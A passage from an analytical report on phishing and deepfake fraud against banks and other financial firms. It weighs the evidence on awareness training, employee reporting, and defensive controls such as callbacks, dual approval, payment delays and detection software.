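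Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of those who fell for one email never fell for another, which they take as evidence that immediate feedback works. Over the year, 5.1% of the emails succeeded. If training had no effect and every employee had the same 5.1% chance of falling for each of ten emails, about 78% of those who fell at least once would do so exactly once. The observed share is no higher than that, so it does not show that feedback works.

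The study's figures for new employees are more informative. Newcomers made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the successful deceptions, making them at least three times as likely as their colleagues to be deceived. The group's training may have protected the longer-serving staff, but newcomers also don't yet know what a normal message from human resources looks like. They had also had some training, since each had to take an online course and pass a ten-question test before getting access to internal systems. If anything in the programme helped, it was probably the repeated practice more than the course. There was also no significant short-term change after the company-wide awareness sessions in June and October.

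Training companies report much larger improvements. KnowBe4 (2025), which sells both the courses and the simulations, reports that the share of employees likely to fall for phishing drops from 33.1% to 4.1% after 12 months of its training. The company calls this an 86% reduction, though a fall from 33.1% to 4.1% is about 88%. For large financial institutions, it claims a fall from 44.7% to under 5%.

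This benchmark doesn't show what happened at similar firms that bought no training. Customers that keep up a programme for a year may be more careful than those that give up, and their employees may learn to recognise the supplier's emails without getting better at spotting a criminal's. KnowBe4 also has an interest in the result. That doesn't make its figures false, but a prospective customer should want to see a comparison group before paying.

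Tóth and colleagues use KnowBe4's 4.1% failure rate as an industry average and note that their own companies ended the year close to it. But KnowBe4's average started at 33.1% and theirs at 8.5%, and Verizon's median for email simulations is only 1.4%. These differences probably reflect the difficulty of the lures and the definition of failure as much as the quality of the staff, so two programmes that both finish near 4% may not have achieved the same thing.

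Gosler's paper contains several similar figures. Organisations with awareness training supposedly saw 70% fewer social engineering attacks. After criminals stole client data from a law firm, monthly simulations and tailored training cut its click rate from 32% to 4% in six months. SoSafe, another training company, claims that high-quality training raised the share of users able to spot phishing from 11% to 64%. Gosler mentions no untrained comparison group for any of these figures. The law firm's employees had also just experienced a real attack, which may have taught them more than the simulations.

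Training seems to do more to increase reporting than to reduce clicking. One employee who reports an email can protect everyone else who received it, even if several colleagues have already clicked. DomainTools relays 2025 figures in which 21% of employees trained in the previous 30 days reported a simulated phishing email, compared with 5% of the others. Employers that train often may also make reporting easy, so training may not explain the whole difference. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found much less change in clicking. A median of 1.5% of employees still clicked despite repeated training, and the report suggests that there may be a limit to what education can achieve.

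Even inside financial companies, researchers can compare trained staff with an untrained control group, which is better than only comparing staff before and after training. The programme of CERIAS (2026), a security research centre at Purdue University, includes a study that used such a control group, with about 4,000 people at a US-based financial technology firm.

### What the rules require

Most financial firms have to train their staff, whatever the evidence on whether training works. New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, Part 500, requires awareness training for all personnel at least once a year. The training must cover social engineering and reflect the risks identified in the company's own assessment.

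The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, makes security awareness programmes a compulsory part of staff training. The programmes must include senior management as well as ordinary employees, at a level that suits each person's job. The card industry's own standard, PCI DSS, applies by contract to businesses that handle card data. It requires training when a person joins and then at least once every 12 months, with phishing and social engineering among the subjects. Firms must also review the programme every year and update it for new threats.

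These clauses specify who needs training, how often and, in part, on what topics, but none requires a firm to prove that its employees fall for fewer frauds afterwards. Supervisors' advice is similar. CSBS tells managers to compare completed courses with their due dates and to escalate non-compliance. It also suggests using click and report rates to guide later training, but sets no level that a bank must reach. A bank can easily show an examiner that 99% of its staff finished the course, but proving that the course prevented a loss would require a comparison that nobody has asked the bank to make.

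The duty to train everyone also makes it hard to justify a control group that never gets trained. A firm could still learn a lot by comparing two kinds of training, or by training half its staff in the spring and the rest in the autumn.

### How AI might help

Some supporters hope that AI will make training more effective, for instance by adapting lessons to each employee's past mistakes. In *Potential of AI for User-Centric Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2025), Frank, Brennecke and colleagues examined which uses of AI look most promising. They searched the academic literature, narrowed 2,638 records to 19 papers and drew ten possible measures from them. They then ran a Delphi study, in which experts rank options, see the group's combined answers and rank the options again. The experts worked in IT or security in the financial sector and used AI at least weekly. Their suggestions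 brought the list to 13 measures.

After three rounds, the experts ranked insider threat detection first, with an average rank of 2.81. It uses AI to pick out suspicious behaviour by people inside the firm, so it is closer to surveillance than to teaching. Simulations of real attacks came second (3.60), followed by recommending training for particular employees (5.00) and predicting who is susceptible to phishing (5.21). An assistant that would warn employees as they work, for example about a suspicious link in an email, came fifth. The experts had added this measure themselves, and it would take over part of the judgement that training tries to improve.

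Training that adapts to each employee ranked only eighth. Using AI to keep course content up to date ranked last, which is surprising because supporters often complain that courses lag behind the criminals.

The ranking reflects what people in the industry expect to be useful. Only 22 experts, 27% of those invited, completed the final round, and most of the invitations went to members of Prolific, an online pool of paid research participants. Frank and colleagues describe the result as a forecast. They did not test whether any of the 13 measures makes employees harder to deceive, and they suggest that other researchers use the list to test and compare the measures.

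## The case that organisations, not employees, are the weak point

Critics such as Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, accept that employees make mistakes, but argue that employers write the rules, choose the software and set the deadlines, and that changing those usually works better than trying to change people. The case for training often starts from the idea that users are the weakest link in security. That idea was already familiar when Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, called users "the famously weak link in any security chain" before arguing that they were behaving sensibly.

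### Passwords and the "enemy within"

The best-known reply to the weakest-link view is a study of passwords, *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999), prompted by the rising cost of resetting forgotten ones. It drew on 139 questionnaires, about half of them from a technology company, and on interviews with 30 people at that company and a construction company. A later set of slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, identifies the technology company as the British telecoms group BT.

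Half of the people who filled in the questionnaire said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. Employees explained that they had too many passwords and had to change them too often. One wrote each password down because the company required a new one every month, and others used the same name with a different number at the end. The rule was meant to limit the damage from stolen passwords, but it led employees to choose and store passwords in ways that made them easier to steal.

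Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle. Security departments saw users as "inherently insecure" and told them as little as possible about threats. Users then had to guess what needed protecting, and often rated customer databases and financial data as less sensitive than personnel files. When they broke rules that got in the way of their work, security departments took this as more proof of carelessness and made the rules stricter. Adams and Sasse wanted security staff to treat users as partners and design rules around the way people work.

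They still saw a need for training, because they blamed much of the insecure behaviour on poor knowledge, and they wanted employers to explain how attackers crack passwords. Not every employee they interviewed was a victim of bad design. One used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that the colleagues would be blamed if anything went wrong.

The argument of the 1999 study also applies to deception, which the study didn't cover. If IT support staff routinely ask employees for their passwords, an impostor who does the same will sound normal. An employer that bans the practice makes the impostor's request stand out, even if employees get no better at detecting lies.

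### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks of complying, including ones they only expected, against the benefits. The "compliance budget" is the amount of security effort a person will accept before they stop complying. Each rule uses up some of it, so the burden builds up over many small tasks. *Designing for the Human Element in Security* adds that this burden depends on how demanding a rule feels, which may differ from the time it takes.

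A payments clerk may already have to change passwords every month, approve logins on a phone all day and finish several online courses a year. If the bank adds a callback for every change to a supplier's details, the clerk may skip it, even though it is more useful than all the other rules combined, or may do it and drop something else. The bank should therefore decide which old rule to remove before it adds a new one.

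Seventeen interviews can't show how large anyone's budget is, but they fit with later work. *Comply or die is dead* draws on interviews with 126 employees and gives the perceived conflict between security and productive work as the main reason for breaking policies. It also criticises employers who rely on sanctions to enforce them. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020), from Bentham's Gaze, argues that employers make mistakes more likely when they leave busy staff to find their own time for security.

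### When ignoring advice is rational

Herley argues that following a piece of security advice makes sense only if the effort is less than the harm it prevents, which is the reduction in the chance of becoming a victim multiplied by the damage a victim suffers. He estimated that 0.37% of US internet users fell victim to phishing each year, and assumed that each victim spent ten hours sorting it out. Averaged over all users, that is about 2.2 minutes each a year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long as the average loss it is meant to prevent.

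Those figures are old, and they describe consumers, whose banks usually refund the stolen money. At work, the employer pays for the employees' time and also bears the loss, so a bank can compare the two costs itself.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 employees who each work 220 days a year, and an hour of each employee's time costs $60. If the bank tells them all to spend one extra minute a day checking links and senders' addresses, this takes about 36,700 hours a year and costs $2.2 million. Suppose fraudulent emails cost the bank $1.5 million in an average year and the extra minute prevents a fifth of this, or $300,000. The advice costs about seven times what it saves, and would lose money even if it prevented all of the fraud.

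If the bank asked only the 200 people who can enter or approve large payments, their time would cost $44,000. The saving would still be close to $300,000, almost seven times the cost, if nearly all the losses came from payments they handle.

These numbers are illustrative, and rare disasters could change them. A 2% yearly chance of losing $100 million would add $2 million to the average annual loss. Universal advice would then save $700,000, which is still less than it costs, but by a much smaller margin. Few banks could say whether their own chance is 2% or 0.2%.

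An individual employee weighs this differently from the bank, because a minute spent on a security check comes out of their working day, while the loss from an attack falls on the bank. Punishing employees who fall for an attack gives them more reason to check, but also a reason to hide mistakes.

Herley says that most security advice has some benefit, and he does not encourage anyone to ignore it. He recommends ranking advice by importance, withdrawing outdated advice and aiming education at the people most at risk, all of which a training manager could accept.

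### What bank employees report

Critics of the weakest-link view also argue that employees notice some attacks that filters miss, and will tell the security team if reporting is easy and nobody punishes them for being wrong. Two large studies give some idea of how well this works.

In *An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank*, Doing, Barbaro and colleagues (2024) examined 50,000 emails that employees of a bank reported between January 2022 and the start of April 2023. The bank had about 60,000 employees. The paper doesn't name it, but two of the authors worked at ING in the Netherlands. Employees could report a suspicious email by pressing a button or forwarding it. An outside company then assessed the email and told them the result.

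| Outside company's verdict | Share of all reports | Share without simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 34.8% | 45% |
| Malicious | 26.1% | 34% |
| The bank's own phishing simulation | 23.4% | – |
| No direct threat, but best ignored | 13.3% | 17% |
| Could not be classified | 2.5% | 3% |

Excluding the bank's own exercises, 45% of the reports concerned harmless emails. This isn't surprising, because the harmless emails looked so much like the malicious ones. Of the harmless emails reported, 80% put the reader under time pressure, compared with 72% of the malicious ones. The bank's course taught employees to look out for time pressure, which means many of these reports came from employees following their training.

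In December 2022, the bank sent employees a genuine email that gave them 60 minutes to change their expired passwords. So many people reported it that it produced a visible peak in the data. *Learning from phishing emails* (Doing, 2023), an earlier thesis on the same bank, attributes a jump from 50 to 350 harmless reports a day to a single email, probably this one. The bank had taught its staff to distrust such messages, and it could have prevented most of those reports by wording the email differently.

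Doing and colleagues conclude that a reporting system must allow for reports of harmless emails. They recommend answering reports quickly, because an employee who reports a genuine request may put off the work until someone confirms that it is safe. At this bank, reported emails also went straight to the deleted items folder, so employees had to retrieve the genuine ones. The researchers want banks to take these delays and the extra work into account, and to reassure people who report a harmless but suspicious email that they did the right thing. A reply that says only "not phishing" could discourage them from reporting again.

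The evidence that exercises improve reporting is weaker. After the main simulation in November 2022, reports of harmless emails seemed to rise while reports of malicious ones did not, and Doing and colleagues warn that other events could explain even that rise. They also see value in the few reported emails that nobody could classify, since employees may have spotted threats that the software missed. By the paper's definition, however, most of those reports lacked information, such as the text of the email.

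### How fast and how accurate the reports are

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022) also measured speed. They worked with a company that had more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees, who could report them with a new button in the email program.

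About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate for all 15 months. In the last five months, their reports of real attacks also let the researchers identify 252 large phishing campaigns totalling 28,830 emails.

Lain and colleagues put the accuracy of the reports at 68%, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. Those figures appear to include reports of the company's own phishing simulations, which would inflate them. Of 7,191 reports about real emails, 49% concerned harmless messages and 33% spam or unwanted newsletters, which leaves about 18% for phishing and other malicious emails. The share of harmless messages is close to the bank's 45%.

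The many false alarms mattered less because software sorted most of the reports. IT staff had to decide only 689 cases, or about one and a half a day, and they overruled the software in 50 of them. That workload does not include the time employees spent waiting for an answer about an email they might need.

### Whether the warning comes in time

A report is most useful if it arrives before anyone has clicked. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, propose a measure of this, the Organizational Inoculation Index:

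Index = time of first click − time of first report

The index is positive when the first report comes before the first click. Suppose 500 employees receive the same phishing email at 9:00, one reports it at 9:10, and the first click comes at 9:34. The index is 24 minutes, or 0.4 hours, which is how long the security team has to protect everyone before that click. If the first click had come at 9:04, the index would have been minus six minutes.

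Rozema and Davis sent one simulated phishing email to each of 12,511 employees at a US financial technology firm. Training made no significant difference to clicks or reports. Seventeen of the email templates drew both a click and a report. The report came first for nine of them (52.9%), and the median index was 0.4 hours.

A report came before a click for nine of the 17 templates. Almost as many employees reported the emails (9.6%) as clicked on them (10.4%), so this would happen about half the time if both groups reacted equally fast. With only 17 templates, the true share could easily be a third or two-thirds.

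Somebody has 24 minutes to see the report, decide that the email is malicious, find the other copies, and remove them or block the link. A good team might manage this when there are few reports, but the bank's employees sent about 150 per working day, and the first report of a real attack looks much like the others. Rozema and Davis think the response would have to be automatic. Software that deleted every email after one report would also delete many genuine ones, so a bank would do better to hold back the remaining copies until someone has checked.

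Reporting can still help when the index is negative. If 40 people would eventually click and the security team removes the email after the third click, it protects the other 37. That may not save the bank if the attacker needs only one stolen password, but it often limits the damage.

The index means very little when a fraudster contacts only one person. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing email reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, one of them very probably within five minutes. With a single recipient, the same rates mean an 8% to 25% chance that anyone reports it, and no colleague can raise the alarm first. The index is undefined if the recipient reports the message without clicking, or clicks without reporting. Rozema and Davis acknowledge that its usefulness against spear phishing is unclear.

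The costliest frauds on financial firms were of this kind. At Fideuram, the criminals wrote to the chairman and the head of treasury on WhatsApp, which has no button for alerting the bank's security team. In the New York case, the fake nondisclosure agreement gave the employee a reason not to report anything. The group allegedly used the same story on thousands of companies, so a report could still have helped other firms if the first company to recognise the story had shared it quickly.

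### Simulations, blame and silence

Critics say that employers who deceive their own staff with simulated phishing damage the trust on which reporting depends. The evidence for such harm is thin. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that exercises can waste employees' time and create distrust towards the company, but they did not measure either effect. They do mention one incident, in which the company cancelled a simulated executive impersonation email because it caused too much confusion. Of the company's exercises, this one most resembled the frauds in Milan and New York.

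Rozema and Davis left out distressing stories, such as a family emergency, to avoid upsetting staff. Criminals don't avoid such stories, so an employer has to choose between realistic exercises and considerate ones. Neither team measured stress or compared employees who received simulations with employees who received none. The claim that simulations make people anxious is plausible, but these studies don't show how often they do or how long the anxiety lasts.

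Punishment probably matters more than the exercise itself. The AFP survey found that some employers dismiss staff for repeated failures. An employee there who has just typed a password into a false page has a good reason to keep quiet, at the moment when the security team most needs to know. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, only 6% of people who took a dangerous action, such as entering a password, and did not see a training page afterwards immediately reported the email. Most of the others may not have realised what had happened, so the figure does not show how many kept quiet out of fear.

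For *Phishing Reporting in Organizations*, Burda, Allodi and colleagues interviewed 49 employees of a European university who had reported suspicious emails. The employees' main motive was to protect the organisation and their colleagues. Some felt responsible, some wanted to fight back against the attackers, and some were unsure and reported the email just in case. The university ran no official phishing training at the time, yet 1,460 people reported 8,369 suspicious emails in about two years. The IT team did, however, tell them what became of their reports.

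All 49 people in the university study had already reported something, so they can't explain why others stay silent. Earlier interviews cited by Burda and colleagues suggest that some employees misjudge their own liability or doubt their ability to deal with phishing. The study's participants said they were more likely to report a convincing fake than a crude one, but other research has found that convincing fakes get fewer reports, presumably because fewer people recognise them. Even willing employees can report only what they notice, so some of the best attacks would go unreported even in an ideal culture.

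Feedback seems to encourage reporting, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Lain and colleagues found that employees who received confirmation of a correct report went on to report more. However, employees could receive confirmation only if they had reported at least one malicious or simulated email. People who report often are more likely to meet that condition, so the comparison was biased in favour of feedback. A fairer comparison would have been between everyone the company had randomly chosen to receive feedback and everyone else.

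### Replies from the other side

Supporters of training answer that individuals do differ, whatever the organisation does. In the same experiment, 32% of participants clicked on at least one of the eight emails, about 10% clicked on two or more, and one person fell for six.

Chance explains most of the repeated clicking. The company had put warnings on the emails that two-thirds of the participants received, and the remaining third made 59% of all the clicks. If employees had differed only in the warnings they saw, about 8% would still have clicked at least twice. In fact, 10% did, so a small group may be easier to deceive, and chance can hardly explain the person who fell for six emails. A bank has good reason to identify such people before it lets them release payments. It shouldn't do so on the basis of two failed simulations, because most employees who fail two would be ordinary people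 who had been unlucky.

A policy that never blames employees also has a drawback. The employee who borrowed colleagues' passwords did so to avoid responsibility, not because a badly designed system was confusing. Employers need to be able to punish someone who knowingly breaks a rule, and staff need to know that an honest mistake is different. The two are hard to distinguish when an employee has skipped a callback because of a tight deadline.

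The other reply is that a habit of speaking up takes time to build, whereas a bank can buy a course this month. Even at the bank that Doing and colleagues studied, which had a report button and answered reports quickly, only about 500 people, or less than 1% of the staff, reported anything in a typical week. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, 71% of participants never reported an email in 15 months. These numbers are less discouraging than they look, because one report can be enough to expose a mass phishing campaign, but staff in both studies were still a long way from acting as an alarm system.

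Within weeks, an employer can add a report button, reword its own emails to look less like phishing, and drop a pointless password rule. Convincing staff that they can safely report a costly mistake takes longer, because they will judge by how managers treat the first colleague who reports one.

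## The case for checks that do not rely on spotting a fake

Employees can question or report only what seems odd to them, and a good fraud seems normal until the money is gone. Some regulators and security specialists therefore want firms to assume that criminals will sometimes fool their staff, and to set up payments and logins so that fooling one person isn't enough. Employees then follow a procedure that a caller with a fake voice can't complete, so they don't have to judge whether the voice is real.

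Even if a firm's employees spot 95% of attempted frauds, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Barr (2025), speaking as a governor of the US Federal Reserve in *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, said that a failed attempt costs criminals little, while a single failed defence can cost a bank a great deal. If a second check stops 95% of the frauds that employees miss, and doesn't fail for the same reasons they do, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 12%.

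### What regulators recommend

Barr says banks can check a payment at two points, by confirming who is sending it and by examining who will receive it. A cloned voice may get past the first check, but the money still has to go to an account that the criminals can use. He wants banks to review suspicious recipients before paying them, and customers to accept "a little friction". He supports these checks alongside staff training and software that detects fakes. He was speaking for himself rather than for the Federal Reserve.

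In October 2024 the New York Department of Financial Services sent a letter about the risks of AI to the firms it regulates, which number more than 3,000 according to Insurance Journal (2024). McDermott Will & Schulte's *NYDFS Issues Letter Highlighting Cybersecurity Risks of AI* (2024) describes the letter as non-binding guidance on using the state's existing cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, to counter those risks. Part 500 is binding, but the letter adds no requirements to it.

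An alert from FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, deals mainly with customers who open accounts using AI-generated identity documents. It mentions only briefly that criminals impersonate executives to make employees send money. The checks it describes as good practice are advice, although US financial firms are already legally required to report suspicious transactions.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a paper on deepfakes on 18 September 2025. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on Cyber Risks Associated with Deepfakes* (2025) describes the MAS measures as ones that firms "could implement". Linklaters' *Singapore MAS sounds the alarm on deepfake dangers for FIs* lists among them ways to verify senders and, for high-risk transactions, extra verification and separation of duties,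 so that no single person controls every step. Linklaters calls the standards extremely high and says MAS clearly expects firms to take the threat seriously, so a firm in Singapore would be unwise to ignore the paper. However, the paper doesn't settle how much a small firm has to do.

The *Joint Advisory on Scams Involving Digital Manipulation*, issued in March 2025 by the Singapore Police Force, Monetary Authority of Singapore and Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, told businesses to confirm urgent transfers directly with the right people through established channels. It also told them to examine video calls for signs of manipulation. The second piece of advice can weaken the first, because an employee who finds no signs of manipulation may feel no need to call anyone. In the frauds that the advisory describes, some victims discovered the deception by contacting the real executives and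 lawyers, but only after they had transferred the money.

### Callbacks

An employee making a callback ends the conversation, rings the number on file and asks the person to state the amount and the account, because someone in a hurry may agree without checking if the employee reads them out. The employee enters the payment only after this call. A callback defeats a voice clone because a criminal can place a call in an executive's name but usually can't answer the executive's telephone. It also works when criminals have taken over a supplier's mailbox.

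A callback fails if the number is wrong, as it was when the accounts payable staff in the AFP survey called the number in the fraudulent email. A criminal could also ask the firm to update a supplier's telephone number, then request new bank details a few weeks later, so a change of contact details needs the same check as a change of bank details. Criminals can also hijack a genuine number.

A callback can also fail if the employee uses a genuine number but calls the wrong person. If Fideuram's head of treasury had telephoned the chairman, the chairman himself would have confirmed the transfers in good faith. Only a call to the chief executive, in whose name the criminals had written, would have exposed the fraud. The employee therefore has to call the person who supposedly gave the original instruction, not whoever passed it on.

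In the New York case, the criminals gave the employee a lawyer to telephone, and that call took the place of a callback. The employee could have looked up the law firm's main number independently and asked for the lawyer by name. That call would probably have reached the real lawyer.

How often staff call back to confirm a request matters more than small improvements in the call itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that a callback exposes 95% of frauds when someone makes it, but employees skip it in a quarter of cases because the request seems urgent. Callbacks then stop 0.75 × 0.95, or about 71%, of the frauds. Raising the 95% to 99% brings the total to only 74%, whereas cutting skipped calls to one in twenty brings it to 90%. A bank can reduce skipped calls by setting its payment software to refuse a transfer until a second employee has recorded the callback. Barr and the Singapore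 agencies both recommend confirming unusual requests through a separate channel, but they don't say how often people skip this step or how much money it saves.

### Dual approval

Dual approval stops a deceived or dishonest employee from sending money alone. It helps less if the two approvers tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each approver misses a particular kind of fraud 30% of the time. If their judgements are independent, both miss it in 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of cases. Now suppose that in half of all cases the second approver simply accepts the first one's view, perhaps because both believe that the same executive wants the payment. The pair then does no better than one person in those cases, so the combined miss rate is half of 30% plus half of 9%, or 19.5%. If the second approver always follows the first, the rate returns to 30% and the second approval catches no additional fraud.

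The result can be even worse if the criminals approach both approvers. At Fideuram, they prepared the head of treasury before the chairman's request reached him. If such preparation raises each approver's chance of missing the fraud to 60%, both will miss it 36% of the time even when they decide independently, which is more often than one unprepared approver would miss it alone.

A bank can make approvals more independent by giving the second approver different information. The first approver might check the request, while the second checks the receiving account without seeing the first one's notes. The second approver should also report to a different manager, and neither should know in advance who the other will be. A small firm with a three-person finance team can't do much of this, but it can at least require the second approver to make the callback.

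### Checking and delaying the payment

Before releasing a payment, a bank can check that the receiving account belongs to the intended recipient. Some payment systems let it compare the name on the payment with the name the receiving bank holds. For an existing supplier, it can compare the account with the one used for the last payment. This catches invoices that criminals send in a real supplier's name with someone else's account number.

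Checking that the recipient's name matches the account offers no protection when the fraudster has already given the victim a reason to pay an unfamiliar company. Fideuram's chairman expected to pay companies he didn't know. Il Post reports that emails apparently from the law firm supplied both the company names and the account details, so the payments would have matched the paperwork. FinCEN found that criminals had also opened accounts under false identities, probably made with AI, and used them to receive money from other frauds. Name checks are often unavailable for international transfers.

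It is more useful to ask whether the recipient makes sense. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) reports that the money in the New York case went to accounts in nine countries, including Slovakia, Greece and the United Arab Emirates. A first payment of millions of dollars to one of those countries would be unusual for many American firms, though a story about an international takeover helps to explain it. Only the receiving bank can see some of the warning signs FinCEN lists, such as new accounts with rapid transactions and money that leaves immediately after it arrives. This may be why a Portuguese bank was the first to warn Fideuram.

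A firm can also delay the first payment to any new account, for example by 48 hours. Criminals rely on urgency, and a delay gives the employee time to think and the real executive time to hear about the deal. But a delay helps only if someone has to use it to check the instruction, preferably by calling the person who supposedly gave it. At Fideuram, the warning came two days after the first payment, from a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money. If Fideuram had held the payments back, that bank would have had nothing to report, so a delay alone might not have exposed the fraud.

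The delay may also be too short. The Arup employee asked head office about the transaction roughly a week after the first contact. Criminals who know about the rule can also send a small invoice first, wait until the account is no longer new, and then ask for millions. Capping the amount that can be paid to an account in its first few weeks would deal with that. Some genuine payments can't wait two days, such as those completing a takeover at an agreed hour, but a firm usually knows about these in advance and can check the account early.

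### Code words and personal questions

Two people who often arrange payments can agree on a code word when they meet, and refuse to send money to any caller who doesn't know it, however convincing the voice is. A personal question can also verify a caller, and needs no preparation. Barr describes a call to a Ferrari executive from someone who imitated the chief executive's voice, including his southern Italian accent. The executive exposed the fraud by asking a question that only the real chief executive could answer.

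This method is cheap and suits a small group of senior managers. It works less well across a large bank, where thousands of employees would need code words for people they have never met. Someone may reveal the word by writing it in an email that criminals are reading, or by saying it first and asking the caller to confirm it. The answer to a personal question may appear in an old interview. An employee who suspects nothing won't ask unless the firm requires the question for every request of a certain kind.

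Code words do not protect against an impostor who poses as an outsider, such as a government minister, with whom few business people share a code word. In 2025, according to Reuters, fraudsters imitated an Italian minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million abroad.

### Logins and the help desk

Many firms use multifactor authentication, which requires at least two kinds of proof to log in, such as a password and a code sent by text message. This stops a criminal who has only the password, but not one who persuades the employee to read out the code or sets up a fake login page that immediately passes the password and code to the real one.

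FinCEN recommends versions of multifactor authentication that resist phishing. In a common design, the employee's telephone, laptop or a small hardware key stores a secret that never leaves the device. When the employee logs in, the real site sends a random number and the device uses the secret to sign it. The device does this only for the web address where the employee registered. A false site has a different address, so the criminals receive no signature that they can use, even if the employee believes the site is real.

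The protection covers only the login. An employee who has logged in properly can still wire money to a criminal or approve a connection to the criminal's software, as may have happened at Allianz Life. Employees also lose their devices and need the help desk to register new ones, so a criminal who can't get past the login can call the help desk and claim to be an employee who has lost a device.

At the casino Gosler describes, the impostor got a new login within ten minutes. Before issuing a new login, a help desk should end the call and phone the employee on a number already on file. If the caller says that phone is the one they lost, the help desk can ask the employee's manager to confirm the request, again on a known number, or ask the caller to come to an office with identification. Asking for a date of birth or Social Security number is a poor alternative, because thefts like the one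 at Allianz Life give criminals the answers.

A live video check is harder to fake than a set of answers, but FinCEN warns that people using deepfake identities may claim repeated technical problems or ask to switch to another means of communication. They can also use software that replaces the camera feed with a prepared video. FinCEN's warning concerns customers, but a help desk can expect the same excuses. The help desk needs a rule that an unfinished check counts as failed, whatever the reason. This will sometimes leave an honest employee unable to work for a day, so the bank can offer temporary access to email and calendars, but not to payment systems or customer records.

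### Software that detects fakes

Detection software estimates how likely material is to be fake by looking for traces that AI generation may leave in sound, video or a file's metadata. Barr says such tools can find inconsistencies that people miss, and describes systems that flag suspicious transactions for review by other means. The MAS paper recommends installing detectors on employees' work laptops and phones to warn them during calls. Employees then don't have to recognise a fake themselves, but the check still depends on the software recognising it.

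In October 2025, Barr told community bankers that fraud-detection products had become cheaper because more firms were selling them, Banking Dive reports. Lower prices do not show that the products are accurate, and his April speech gives no accuracy figures. Suppliers' advertised figures are a poor guide if they come from clean recordings. A bank needs to know how the software performs on compressed telephone calls and on voices from generators released after the supplier built the detector. It could find out by having staff make test calls with cloned voices, much as MAS recommends simulated deepfake attacks on face and voice recognition systems.

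Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms, because nearly all calls are genuine. If 200 people at a large bank can enter or approve big payments, and each takes ten calls a day on 220 days a year, they take 440,000 calls a year. If five of those calls are fake and the detector catches 90% of fakes, it will find four or five. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the genuine calls, it will raise about 4,400 false alarms, or 20 a day. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real, and employees would soon start ignoring the alarms.

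The bank could limit warnings to calls that lead to a payment request, and require a callback after each warning. But if it already requires a callback for every such request, the detector adds little. It could also do harm if employees take the absence of a warning as proof that the caller is genuine, just as the Arup employee took the familiar faces in the meeting as proof that it was real.

Criminals can also avoid detection software by choosing where the conversation takes place. In the Singapore cases, the targets received WhatsApp messages, and the false lawyers sent documents to the targets' personal email addresses. A detector on a work laptop can't analyse a call to a personal phone. It also has nothing to detect when an impostor calls the help desk in their own, unaltered voice.

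### How the checks performed in real frauds

The best example for this view is the New York investment firm that the criminals approached in October 2024. They completely deceived their target, but the firm lost nothing because its operations department stopped the $2.85 million transfer "at the last moment", according to *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026).

The same indictment includes less encouraging examples, in which three named financial victims lost a total of $18.9 million: $11.6 million at the UK financial technology company, $4.6 million at the mutual fund company and $2.7 million at the Rhode Island bank. Such firms normally have approval rules too, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether staff followed them or whether the criminals had prepared the second approver as well.

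At Fideuram, the payments were made on the chairman's instruction, and a second signature from someone who trusted him and the chief executive would have added little protection. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the criminals had contacted the operations staff in New York, so those staff could review the transfer without having heard the criminals' story. That may explain why the outcomes differed, though the operations staff may simply have been lucky.

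### Cost, rank and refusal

Managers often complain that these checks take too much time. Suppose a bank makes 50 callbacks a day and each takes ten minutes. Over 220 working days, staff would spend about 1,830 hours on them, which would cost $110,000 at $60 an hour. Preventing one $2.85 million fraud every 25 years would cover that cost. This estimate leaves out delayed deals and annoyed customers, which could easily cost more than the staff time.

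Barr notes that the customers who are the most valuable targets may also dislike extra steps the most, and thinks they ought to value a bank that takes precautions. Some may still prefer to move to a faster bank. This objection is much weaker when the instruction comes from inside the firm, because a bank that calls back its own chief executive doesn't inconvenience any customers.

Senior people may also be able to override the checks, for example by waiving a delay or telling the treasury that a callback is unnecessary. If a chairman can do this by telephone, so can anyone who sounds like him. The MAS paper recommends extra verification for staff with special privileges, whereas many organisations verify their leaders less. A bank could remove the override from its payment software, or give it to someone outside the executive's chain of command, such as the head of risk. Neither arrangement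 is perfect, because real emergencies happen and the people who approve the rules can usually change them.

Finally, someone has to be willing to use the check. One call to the number that Fideuram's chairman already had for the chief executive would have ended the fraud before the first payment, and the chairman outranked almost everyone who might have objected to the delay. Calling back spares a junior employee from having to recognise a fake voice, but it is harder for them than for a chairman because they may be keeping their real boss waiting. A written rule that applies to everyone makes a refusal less personal, especially if the chief executive has told staff in advance to hang up and call back.

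## Why employees comply: psychology, workload, hierarchy and culture

An employee may skip a required callback because the boss is waiting, the request looks routine or forty other payments have to go out that afternoon. Employees may comply with a fraudulent request mainly because of their own traits, the message or the workplace, and the main cause affects how much a bank can expect from training, changes to working conditions and independent checks.

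### Principles of influence

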